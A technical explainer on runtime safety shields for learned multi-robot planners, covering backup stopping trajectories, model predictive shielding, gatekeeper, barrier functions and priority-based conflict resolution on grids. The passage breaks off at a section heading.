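# Backup trajectories for learned multi-robot planners: how a runtime shield prevents collisions and what it cannot guarantee

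## Learned planners for robot teams and why they need a shield

Multi-robot motion planning is the problem of moving several robots through a shared space, each to its own goal, without collisions. It arises with warehouse vehicles, drone fleets and automated parking. Engineers have long used either search algorithms that work out every path in advance or avoidance rules that each robot applies as it moves. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to solve the problem. Such a network, called a *learned policy*, maps a robot's observations to a probability for each possible next action. It runs fast and can coordinate a team well, but its training doesn't guarantee that the robots will avoid collisions. Some researchers therefore add a *shield*, a program that checks proposed actions at run time and replaces those it cannot certify as safe. One kind of shield relies on *backup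 trajectories*, which brake the robots to rest without hitting anything. A robot may take a new action only if it and its neighbours will still have such trajectories afterwards. If no action meets this condition, the robot follows the backup trajectory it already has.

### Eight robots and one floor

As an example, eight disc-shaped robots, each 25 centimetres in radius, stand around the edge of a floor six metres square with a few pillars on it. Each robot has to reach a spot on the far side, and the straight lines from starts to goals all cross near the middle. The tests in *GAMBIT* (Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, October 2026) typically used a space of this size and robots of this radius. GAMBIT is a planner that combines a learned policy with backup trajectories, and the paper's statement of the task is convenient to follow.

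The *state* of a robot is its position p and its velocity v. Time advances in *timesteps* of length Δt, here a tenth of a second, and in each timestep the robot holds one acceleration a. Its next position p' and velocity v' are then

p' = p + Δt·v + ½Δt²·a

v' = v + Δt·a

Engineers call this motion model a *double integrator*, because integrating the command twice gives the position. Two robots *collide* if their centres come within two robot radii (50 centimetres here) of each other, and a robot also collides if it touches an obstacle. A robot has reached its *goal* when it is within a small radius of the target point and has nearly stopped. Among collision-free solutions, those with a lower total travel time over all robots are better.

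The velocity term makes the task hard. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Even at full braking, it covers 19 centimetres in the next timestep and is still moving at 1.8 metres per second at the end of it. A full stop takes one second and one metre. Two such robots heading straight at each other must both start braking while their centres are 2.5 metres apart, nearly half the width of the floor. A check covering only one timestep would not detect the danger until the centres were 90 centimetres apart or less. By then the pair would need two metres of free space to stop and would have at most 40 centimetres.

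Much of the theory of coordinating robots ignores the distance a robot needs to stop. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines *multi-agent path finding* (MAPF) as a problem in which agents move on a graph, usually a grid. At each timestep, an agent moves to a neighbouring vertex or waits where it is. Two agents collide if they occupy the same vertex at the same time or cross the same edge in opposite directions. The usual aim is to minimise either the sum of travel times or the time at which the last agent arrives. In the "lifelong" variant, agents keep receiving new goals and the aim is to complete as many as possible. Finding an optimal solution is NP-hard, and in practice exact methods become too slow as the team grows, though fast approximate methods can handle thousands of agents. Because an agent can always wait at its current vertex, the model leaves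 out the braking distance that a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs.

### Why learn the policy at all

A central planner that sees every robot can take momentum into account, but doing so takes time. *db-LaCAM* (Moldagalieva, Okumura et al., 2025) presents one of the faster planners of this type. It planned paths for 50 robots in 20 seconds, on a problem where two earlier planners failed. That is still far too slow for robots that must react to one another ten times a second.

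A planner can reduce the work by restricting each robot to a short list of *motion primitives*, which are fixed control commands, instead of letting it choose among infinitely many accelerations. A primitive can be a sequence of commands, but in GAMBIT it is a single acceleration held for one timestep. On a flat floor, the list has nine entries: full acceleration in each of eight directions, and no acceleration. In three dimensions, it has 27. With nine options each, eight robots have about 43 million joint choices at every timestep, so the planner needs a ranking that puts promising primitives first.

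The obvious way to rank primitives is by how close they bring the robot to its goal. This works until robots get in one another's way. If two robots meet in a gap wide enough for one, one of them has to back out, which ranks badly because it takes that robot further from its goal. GAMBIT is named for this kind of sacrifice, after the chess opening in which a player gives up a pawn for a better position later. Writing rules by hand for which robot should yield, when and for how long takes a lot of engineering, and Jain and colleagues argue that the effort scales poorly as interactions become more complex. Their policy learns the ranking from examples and then from trial and error. It takes in the robot's own velocity, the direction of its goal, a small map of its surroundings, and information passed along from robots within three metres, and it outputs a probability for each primitive. Because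 these inputs are local, Jain and colleagues could train the policy on small teams and run it on much larger ones. When they replaced the learned ranking with a greedy hand-written one and kept the shield, the success rate fell substantially.

Learned planners do not outperform classical ones everywhere. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that researchers mostly test learned planners on grids with 10 to 100 agents, but routinely test classical planners with more than a thousand. The case for learning is stronger for robots with momentum, where classical methods are much more limited. Industry is also interested. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots.

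### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

The usual way to teach a policy to avoid collisions is to make them expensive. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy to maximise an expected total,

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λ·cₜ) ]

where rₜ is the reward for progress at timestep t, cₜ is 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise, λ is the size of the penalty, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The trouble is the E. Say a shortcut between two robots gains 5 units of reward and ends in a crash once in a thousand times. With a penalty of 1,000 the crash costs 1 unit on average, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A penalty of 10,000 makes this shortcut a bad bargain, but a shortcut that fails once in 10,000 times is now worth taking. No finite penalty closes every gap of this kind. A stricter variant of training places a limit on expected cost,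 and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, makes the same point about it: a constraint on an average cannot guarantee any individual action.

Raising λ indefinitely does not work either. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of four-legged robots passing through a gate, warns that under a large penalty, robots may wander locally instead of advancing.

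All this assumes that training finds the best policy for the reward, which it generally doesn't. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class penalties as "soft constraints" and list several ways they fail. The designer may leave something out of the reward, or the robots may meet situations unlike those in training. Also, a policy that outputs probabilities usually gives bad actions a small probability. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, a hundred robots each deciding ten times a second will together make a bad decision every ten seconds on average.

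*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) compared a collision penalty with a shield on a three-by-three grid with two agents, each able to see one cell around it. The policy trained with a collision penalty improved faster than one trained without, but it still collided, and it reached its targets slightly less often. Policies under a shield never collided at any point in training. These rates mean little for a real floor, because the grid had only nine cells and the test counted a collision only when two agents were in the same cell. But the penalty's failure on such a simple problem is some reason to doubt that it would suffice on harder ones. For robots with momentum, Jain and colleagues also trained a version of their policy with a collision penalty and no shield, and it performed poorly.

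### What a shield adds

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. An engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what may happen over time, and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the situation as a game against the environment and computes the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system within those states. It can act before the policy, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after it, by correcting a bad choice. In the paper's example, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield has to slow it long before the edge because by the time anything has visibly gone wrong, braking no longer helps.

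The shield can work without any knowledge of how the policy chooses actions, because the guarantee depends only on the check applied to each proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues write this check as a function φ(s, a), equal to 1 if the shield can verify action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The robot executes the action if φ is 1 and a replacement if φ is 0. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It returns 1 only if every state the action can lead to is free of collisions and also has a verified action. By induction, a robot that starts in a state with a verified action always reaches another such state, so it stays within the safe states.

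The proof is short because it relies on the model, which has to cover everything the real robot and its surroundings might do. Without such a model, the guarantee does not hold. Computing the full set of safe states also becomes impractical for a large team, because the number of joint states multiplies with each robot. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a check that needs less computation. It predicts a single course of action from the new state and verifies that it ends somewhere permanently safe. Braking to a standstill is the natural choice.

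### Velocity obstacles and barrier functions

Robots avoided collisions with one another long before learned planners existed. The *velocity obstacle* of robot A with respect to robot B is the set of velocities at which A would eventually collide with B if B kept its current velocity. A picks a velocity outside this set. The method needs little computation. Sailors used a version of it in port at least as early as 1903, and roboticists have reinvented it several times under different names. Its weakness is the assumption that B keeps its velocity, since in a crowd B is swerving too. The basic form also assumes that a robot can change velocity instantly, although later versions allow for limited acceleration.

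A *control barrier function* is a measure of safety h(x), computed from the state x, that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that the controller must meet at every moment: ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly near the boundary, and may not shrink at all on it. The controller solves a small optimisation problem for the command that meets this condition and lies closest to the one the robot wanted to execute. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, worked out the measure for two double-integrator robots:

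h = √( 2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D) ) − c

Here a₁ and a₂ are the robots' maximum accelerations, d is the distance between their centres, D is the smallest distance allowed, and c is the speed at which they approach each other. For the two robots racing towards each other earlier, with c at 4 metres per second, h reaches zero at exactly 2.5 metres. The formula thus includes the braking distance. A shield with backup trajectories instead computes the braking path step by step, then selects from a list of primitives, whereas a barrier function would adjust a continuous command. Jain and colleagues call their scheme analogous in spirit to control barrier functions.

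### Safety, feasibility, liveness

Robots that are switched off never collide, so a shield must be judged on more than whether it prevents collisions. *Safety* means that no collision ever happens, and *liveness* means that every robot eventually reaches its goal. The distinction goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. Ames and colleagues paraphrase safety as requiring that bad things do not happen, and liveness as requiring that good things eventually do. An intermediate property, *feasibility*, means that the shield finds an action for every robot at every timestep.

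Yang and Yoshida ran an experiment in which the three differed. Two agents moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, either without a shield or under one of two shields. The cautious shield often forced agents to stay where they were, while the permissive one allowed as many moves as it could certify.

| Shield | How far agents see | Collision | No certified action | All agents arrive |
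|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Permissive | Own cell only | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The cautious and permissive shields prevent collisions equally well. But agents almost never reach their destinations under the cautious shield, and the permissive shield runs out of certified actions in a third of the runs when agents cannot sense their surroundings.

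For a robot with momentum, that last outcome is worse than it looks in the table. At 2 metres per second, the robot moves 20 centimetres in the next tenth of a second even if it gets no new command, so a shield that is safe only when it finds an action isn't safe. Barrier functions have the same problem. Every neighbour adds a constraint to the optimisation, but the robot's acceleration is limited, so in a dense crowd there may be no command that satisfies every constraint. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter.

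Liveness is harder to test than safety. A single collision refutes a claim of safety, but a robot that has not arrived yet might still do so, so experimenters usually count arrivals within a time limit. Enforcing safety can also keep robots from reaching their goals. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots that stall short of their goals under barrier functions, and finds that they stop on the boundary of the safe set, where any further progress would endanger safety. Robots are in *deadlock* when they block one another so that none can move on, and in *livelock* when they keep moving, or keep repeating the same actions, without getting closer to their goals. Jain and colleagues prove safety and feasibility for their shield under double-integrator motion, but prove nothing about liveness. When their robots failed to arrive, the cause was mostly livelock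 and never a collision.

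## One robot: never moving without a safe stop in reserve

A single robot among fixed obstacles is the simplest case for a shield with backup trajectories. Jain and colleagues introduce GAMBIT's shield in this setting, then extend it to teams, where the robots' stops must also avoid one another.

### The stopping trajectory

Take a robot in state x, moving at velocity v, and let m be one of its nine motion primitives. The *stopping trajectory* for x and m is the path that results if the robot applies m for one timestep and then brakes as hard as it can, directly against its velocity, until it is at rest. In each braking step it decelerates by

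min( a_max, |v|/Δt )

where a_max is its maximum acceleration, |v| its current speed and Δt the length of a timestep. The term |v|/Δt matters only in the last step, when full braking would make the robot roll backwards.

At every timestep the shield computes nine stopping trajectories, one per primitive, and discards the primitives whose trajectories hit an obstacle. The rest form the *safe primitive set*, and the robot executes the one the policy ranks highest. The check takes little computation because even at 2 metres per second a stopping trajectory has only about a dozen steps.

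Suppose the robot is driving straight at a wall at 1 metre per second, with a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a timestep of 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates for one timestep, it covers 0.11 metres and reaches 1.2 metres per second. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2·a_max), here 0.36 metres, so the robot needs 0.47 metres in all. If it coasts for one timestep and then brakes, it needs 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. If it brakes at once, it needs 0.25 metres. The same calculation for all nine primitives gives:

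| Action in the next timestep | Room needed | Gap of 0.40 m | Gap of 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate straight ahead | 0.47 m | rejected | rejected |
| Accelerate diagonally forwards (left or right) | 0.44 m | rejected | rejected |
| Accelerate sideways (left or right) | 0.36 m | safe | rejected |
| Coast | 0.35 m | safe | rejected |
| Brake diagonally (left or right) | 0.28 m | safe | safe |
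| Brake straight | 0.25 m | safe | safe |

With 0.40 metres between the robot and the wall, the shield rejects only the primitives that accelerate towards the wall. If the policy then selects coasting, a tenth of a second later the gap is 0.30 metres, the speed is still 1 metre per second, and only the braking primitives pass. Braking straight to a stop would leave the robot 5 centimetres from the wall, but it doesn't have to complete the stop. After three braking steps it is 9 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.4 metres per second. Coasting for one step and then braking to a stop now needs only 8 centimetres, so the shield allows coasting again.

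### Why the robot stores its backup

In this example the safe set is never empty, because the robot moves along one of the eight primitive directions and full braking is therefore always on the list. Most velocities don't line up with a primitive. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second in a direction halfway between two primitives, towards a wall square to its path. The best available primitive brakes at 22.5 degrees to the line of travel, so the robot needs about 26 centimetres to stop instead of 25, and drifts 2 centimetres sideways. If it has only 25.5 centimetres left, all nine primitives fail, although braking exactly along the line of travel would be safe. The list also lacks the gentle last step of a stop, because every primitive is either full acceleration or none.

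The shield therefore stores the rest of the last stopping trajectory it certified. The robot follows this backup trajectory whenever the safe set is empty. The backup commands can have any direction and any strength up to the maximum.

The safety proof is a short induction. A robot at rest in free space has a collision-free backup because it can stay where it is. Suppose that at some timestep the robot has a collision-free backup. If the safe set contains a primitive, the robot executes it and stores the remainder of its stopping trajectory, which the shield has just checked. If the safe set is empty, the robot executes the next command of the old backup. The rest of that path is still clear because the obstacles haven't moved. In both cases the robot has a collision-free backup at the next timestep, so it never hits an obstacle.

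As with other shields, the proof holds for any policy, but it assumes that the robot moves exactly as the equations predict, which real robots do only approximately.

### Recoverable states

Some robots cannot simply brake. A walking robot that locks its joints in mid-stride falls over, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) generalizes the argument. The *terminal safe set* is a set of collision-free states in which the robot can remain forever, such as standing upright, hovering or being parked. For a robot that brakes, it consists of all states in which the robot is at rest and clear of obstacles. The *backup policy* is a controller that tries to bring the robot into this set and then keeps it there. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy takes the robot from that state to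 the terminal safe set within N timesteps, passing only through safe states.

By the same induction as before, the backup policy always takes the robot from one recoverable state to another, so a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays safe indefinitely if it departs from the backup policy only for actions that also lead to recoverable states. The shield can establish this by simulating a finite number of steps.

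A shield that relies on the terminal safe set alone can leave the robot hardly able to move. Bastani tested the scheme on a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The terminal safe set here is a small region around the upright, motionless pole, in which a simple feedback controller provably keeps the pole up. Without a policy for returning to this region, the shield had to keep the cart inside it, and the cart hardly moved. With a learned recovery policy, the cart could leave the region and travel much further, though still less far than without a shield. The learned driving policy was trained on runs of 200 timesteps, and at that length it kept the pole within the safe angle even without a shield. On runs of 1,000 timesteps, the unshielded policy was almost never safe, while the shielded version always was.

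Computing every safe state in advance is impractical for a large team and hard even for one robot. The standard method solves a partial differential equation over a grid of states. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) report in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that it works for at most four or five variables. A single robot on a flat floor already has four, two for position and two for velocity. Simulating a backup from the current state requires no grid. Chen and colleagues did this for a quadrotor model with 16 state variables in about 33 milliseconds per decision, including the time to choose a command. However, the shield treats a safe state as unsafe if only a manoeuvre other than the backup would work from there.

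### Three ways to use a backup

Bastani's own shield, *model predictive shielding*, works in three steps:

1. Predict the state that the robot will reach if it takes the policy's proposed action for one timestep.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state to test whether the state is recoverable.
3. If it is, execute the proposed action. If not, execute the backup policy's action from the current state.

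If time runs out, the shield can stop the simulation and treat the state as unrecoverable, because the backup is still available. But model predictive shielding tests only one proposal. If the robot in the example above is 0.40 metres from the wall and the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield makes it brake. GAMBIT's shield would instead test the policy's next choice, which might be to coast.

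A robot may also be safe in a state from which it can no longer stop in time. Suppose it is moving at 2 metres per second, about to clip the corner of a block 80 centimetres ahead. It needs a metre to stop, but it would miss the corner if it shifted 10 centimetres sideways, and the policy plans to accelerate sideways. If the robot swerves for one timestep and then brakes, it has shifted only 7 centimetres when it reaches the corner, so it hits the block. If it swerves for two timesteps before braking, it has shifted 12 centimetres and passes. Model predictive shielding tests only the one-timestep version, so it rejects the swerve. To be safe under that rule, the robot would have had to slow down earlier.

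*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) introduced a method that also tests switching to the backup later. The method starts from the *nominal trajectory*, the path the robot would follow over the next few seconds without a shield.

1. For each of many switching times, build a candidate that follows the nominal trajectory up to that time and the backup from then on.
2. Keep the candidates that stay collision-free and end in the terminal safe set.
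3. Commit the robot to the candidate with the latest switching time. If no candidate is valid, the robot continues on the trajectory to which it is already committed.

The last rule serves the same purpose as GAMBIT's stored stop. Switching as late as possible can leave the robot with a long detour. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) therefore allow any cost function for departing from the nominal trajectory and choose the switching time that minimises it. The robot follows the nominal trajectory exactly until the switch, so the cost up to then is zero. The cost after the switch is therefore an upper limit on how much worse the candidate trajectory is than the best possible safe one, and the robot can compute this limit as it moves.

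Gatekeeper was tested on simulated aircraft that had to fly in formation past 24 danger zones. The aircraft could not stop, so the terminal safe set was the leader's path, which a planner had computed in advance. Computing the whole flight took 3.6 seconds with gatekeeper and 303 seconds with an optimiser that repeatedly replanned the trajectory. Only gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the zones. The optimiser sometimes failed to find a safe trajectory, and a filter with ordinary barrier functions also let aircraft into the zones. The test ignored collisions between the aircraft.

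A *backup control barrier function* uses the backup differently, to limit the command at every moment. For the robot and the wall, Chen and colleagues' measure of safety is the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = gap − v²/(2·a_max)

At a gap of 0.40 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, h is 0.15 metres. If the robot accelerates at rate u (negative for braking), h changes at the rate ḣ = −v·(1 + u/a_max). As with any barrier function, the command must satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h). With α(h) = 5h, this gives u ≤ −0.5, so the robot must brake gently where GAMBIT's shield would let it coast. With α(h) = 10h, it may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. The engineer's choice of α determines how early the robot slows down.

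Full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, so there is always at least one permitted command. An ordinary barrier function cannot guarantee this when acceleration is limited. For more complicated robots there is no formula for h, so the filter simulates the backup and takes the smallest safety margin along the path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal safe set. It then looks for the command closest to the policy's that meets the condition at every point along the path. These extra conditions make choosing a command slower. For a simple car model, it took 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 when the safe set had been computed beforehand.

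### How often the shields intervene

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods by the states in which each leaves the policy's command unchanged. It proves that gatekeeper accepts the command in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the switching times gatekeeper tests include a switch after one timestep. Gatekeeper also accepts the command wherever a backup barrier function does, except possibly at the boundary of the region where the barrier function is inactive.

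In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge on the way is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drives the robot there. Under either model predictive shielding or the backup barrier function, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then drove to the goal.

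The difference arises because the methods require a retreat to be possible at different times. Partway to the goal, the robot may be too far from the pocket to return before the obstacle arrives, but close enough to reach the goal in time. The goal region belongs to the terminal safe set, so a candidate that continues to the goal and stays there is valid. Gatekeeper could find this candidate because it tested switches up to 10 seconds ahead, whereas model predictive shielding tested only a switch after a tenth of a second.

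The other test put a car on a five-lane road. The car's own lane was clear, a moving obstacle occupied the next lane, and the backup was to change to an empty lane beyond it. Model predictive shielding and the backup barrier function changed lanes without need, while gatekeeper drove straight on. The results are averages over five trials per scenario:

| Scenario | Method | Time under the policy's control | Average certified time before switching | Reached goal | Computing time per decision |
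|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | – | no | 10.3 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.3 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper, candidates tested in parallel | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 1.3 ms |
| Road | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | – | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Road | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | yes | 2.6 ms |
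| Road | gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.6 ms |
| Road | gatekeeper, candidates tested in parallel | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.0 ms |

Both scenarios suit gatekeeper, because in each the policy's own path is safe and retreating early is a mistake. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop gatekeeper. The proof holds in general, but five trials of two hand-picked situations are little evidence of how large the advantage usually is. A longer look-ahead also requires a longer forecast, unless the obstacles are fixed. In the hallway, a candidate could run for 22 seconds, 10 under the policy and 12 under the backup, and its certificate is only as good as the prediction of where the obstacle will be during that time. If the look-ahead is very short or the switching times are too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

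### Recovering without giving up progress

A shield can also do better when it overrides the policy. Braking or retreating keeps the robot safe but often takes it no closer to its goal, even where another safe action would. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) define *recovery regret* as the amount by which the backup's action reduces the return the robot can still earn, averaged over the states in which the backup takes over.

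Banerjee and colleagues' shield tests the policy's action exactly as Bastani's does. If the action fails the test, a planner searches five timesteps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states. The planner uses the policy's learned value estimates to judge what happens after the fifth timestep. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, or the ordinary backup action if the planner finds nothing. The guarantee is therefore the same as before. They also prove that the regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, provided that it searches thoroughly enough.

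In the hardest test, the goal lay inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. When a double-integrator robot tried to pass through the first opening, the ordinary shield tended to push it back out. After training with that shield, the robot averaged a return of −0.9 per run, and the shield stepped in about 240 times. With the planner, the average return was 13.0 and the shield stepped in about 24 times. Planning took 0.4 seconds per timestep, too slow for a robot that acts every 0.1 seconds. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is plausible.

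GAMBIT's shield gets some of the same benefit with much less computation by trying the policy's other choices before falling back on the stored stop. It has no planner to compare where those choices would lead several timesteps later, so it depends on the policy to rank them well.

### One backup or several

All of these methods depend on the backup they are given. *Braking within Barriers* (2025), a paper on vehicles with limited acceleration and steering, describes finding a valid backup policy and terminal safe set as the main difficulty. A valid backup can still be a poor one. Chen and colleagues compared backups for a car that had to keep to its lane. One steered back to the centre of the lane at a set speed, and its recoverable set covered only part of the states from which the car could stay safe. Another slowed the car towards a stop and steered harder, and its recoverable set was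 almost identical to the largest possible one.

Braking is a good backup among fixed obstacles because a parked robot stays safe, but it can be the wrong response when obstacles move. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot in a hospital corridor where stretchers filled the full width and moved at 3 metres per second, faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85. If the robot stopped, it was in their way, and if it retreated along the corridor, they caught up with it. It had to enter a side room, wait and come out again.

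Their filter therefore simulates a library of fallback manoeuvres at each timestep, including stopping, reversing, swerving in 12 directions and entering nearby rooms. It discards those that lead to a collision within 7.2 seconds. For each of the others, it computes which commands satisfy a barrier condition based on that manoeuvre. It then selects the manoeuvre that permits the widest range of commands and executes the command in that range closest to the policy's.

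The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases with this filter. When its only fallback was to retrace its route, it succeeded in 14 cases under gatekeeper, 4 under model predictive shielding and none under a backup barrier function. These failures don't contradict the safety proofs, because the moving stretchers had made the fallback invalid. The comparison was also uneven, because the single-fallback methods had no way to enter a room.

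Another version of the library filter had the same manoeuvres but chose whichever changed the policy's command least. It succeeded in only one case, because the smallest immediate change was usually to continue along the corridor until there was no longer time or space to get out of the way. In a crowded warehouse with moving obstacles, even a small library was enough in most trials. A simulated quadrotor failed in 8% of trials with four escape directions and in none with 64. It failed in at least 68% under each method whose only fallback was to retrace its route.

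This flexibility weakens the library filter's guarantee. Most of its manoeuvres need not end in a terminal safe set, so a successful simulation shows only that the robot can avoid a collision for the next few seconds. When every manoeuvre fails in simulation, the filter executes the one with the largest remaining margin, without any guarantee of avoiding a collision. In the hospital test, 12 of the 100 runs ended in a collision or without a permitted command.

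A shield can use a library of fallbacks without weakening the guarantee among fixed obstacles, provided every fallback ends in a terminal safe set. It accepts an action if at least one fallback would work afterwards, and stores that fallback as the backup. The same induction then applies. With a fallback that swerves for two timesteps before braking, the robot that was about to clip the corner of the block could have kept its speed, even under a shield that tests only the next action.

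## Robot teams on a grid: settling conflicts by priority

The safety proof for a single robot assumes that obstacles don't move. In a team, the other robots are obstacles too, and they all choose their next actions at the same time. This problem is simplest in multi-agent path finding on a grid. If all agents wait in their cells, none can collide, so waiting is a backup that never fails. The difficulty is using it rarely enough that the agents still make progress toward their goals.

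### Why good policies still conflict

On a grid, a learned policy gives each agent probabilities for five actions, waiting and four moves, and each agent picks one independently. This causes conflicts even if the policy has learned everything correctly. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, give the example of two agents that meet in a corridor one cell wide. An expert planner would send one agent ahead while the other waits, and it doesn't matter which. A policy that imitates the expert learns that each agent should go half the time. But if the agents choose independently, they both go and collide with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and they both wait and make no progress with probability ¼.

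The researchers trained three existing types of policy on this corridor alone, and each produced a useful pair of actions only about half the time. More training would not help, because each agent's probabilities are already right. In the researchers' own policy, agents exchange tentative choices over several rounds before they act. This raised the share of useful pairs to between 94.8% and 99.9%, depending on the number of rounds, but a shield is still needed for the remaining errors.

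### The naive shield

Li, Gama and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning*, used a very simple shield. If an agent's chosen action would take it into an obstacle or another agent, the agent waits instead. If two agents would swap cells, both wait. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, call this the naive collision shield and note that it may have to repeat its check several times, because an agent that now waits may block another that was about to enter its cell. The process always ends, since every repetition turns at least one move into a wait.

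The naive shield works like model predictive shielding with waiting as the backup. It tests one proposal per agent and ignores the policy's other preferences, so a conflict between two agents can also stop the agents behind them. For example, suppose a corridor is one cell wide, with its cells numbered from left to right. Agent A is in cell 2 and heading right, while agents B, C and D are in cells 4, 5 and 6 and heading left. A and B both choose cell 3, so the shield makes both wait. C then has to wait because it was about to enter B's cell, and D has to wait because it was about to enter C's.

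Nothing has changed at the next timestep, so if the policy depends only on what the robots currently observe, and each robot takes its most likely action, they will propose the same moves again and stay frozen permanently. Li and colleagues acknowledged that robots could remain stuck until time ran out, and counted those runs as failures. This was rarely a serious problem with few robots. With 60 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, at least 57 reached their goals in 97% of runs. But the naive shield does much worse on more crowded grids.

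### PIBT step by step

The simplest way to decide who gives way in the corridor is to rank the agents and let them choose cells in order, but this alone can leave an agent with nowhere to go. Suppose the order is D, A, B, C. D reserves cell 5, which C is about to leave. A reserves cell 3, so B has to stay in cell 4. C is now stuck because D has reserved its cell, B is staying in the cell ahead, and C can't swap places with D.

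Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) solves this problem. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, took the idea of inheritance from real-time computing, where a low-priority task that holds up a high-priority one temporarily receives the higher priority. At the start of each timestep, PIBT does two things:

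1. It updates the priorities. Every agent has a number of its own between 0 and 1, which serves as its starting priority and breaks ties. An agent that is not at its goal gains 1 per timestep, and an agent at its goal drops back to its starting number.
2. It goes through the agents from the highest priority to the lowest, and runs the procedure below for each agent that does not yet have a next cell.

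The procedure for an agent, say X, is as follows:

1. List X's own cell and the free-standing neighbouring cells, meaning those without an obstacle, in order of preference. In the original algorithm, cells closer to X's goal come first.
2. Take the next cell on the list. Skip it if another agent has already reserved it. If X is running the procedure because some agent needs its cell, also skip the cell that agent is in, because the two would swap places.
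3. Reserve the cell for X.
4. If an agent Y is in that cell and has no next cell yet, run the whole procedure for Y at once, ahead of everyone else. This is *priority inheritance*. If Y reports failure, go back to step 2 and try X's next choice. This is *backtracking*.
5. Otherwise, report success.
6. If the list runs out, X stays where it is and reports failure.

In the corridor, D reserves cell 5, and C inherits its priority. C reserves cell 4, and B inherits the priority in turn. B reserves cell 3, which is empty, so B, C and D all succeed. A then chooses, but B has already reserved cell 3, so A waits.

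| Agent, by priority | Current cell | First choice | Naive shield | Priorities alone | PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 5 | waits | moves to 5 | moves to 5 |
| A | 2 | 3 | waits | moves to 3 | waits |
| B | 4 | 3 | waits | waits | moves to 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | waits | has no cell left | moves to 4 |

One timestep later, B is in cell 3 and needs cell 2, where A is. A inherits the priority and has to leave without swapping places with B. If there is a recess beside cell 2, A can step into it, let the others pass and then continue right.

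Okumura and colleagues use seven agents to illustrate backtracking, which the corridor example didn't need. Agent 7 needs agent 6's cell, agent 6 needs agent 5's, and so on down to agent 3, which has no way out. Agent 3 reports failure to agent 4, which has no alternative and reports failure to agent 5. Agent 5 then tries its second choice, agent 1's cell. Agent 1 displaces agent 2, which finds somewhere to go. Agents 7, 6, 5, 1 and 2 all move in the same timestep, while agents 3 and 4 stay put.

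### Why there is always an assignment

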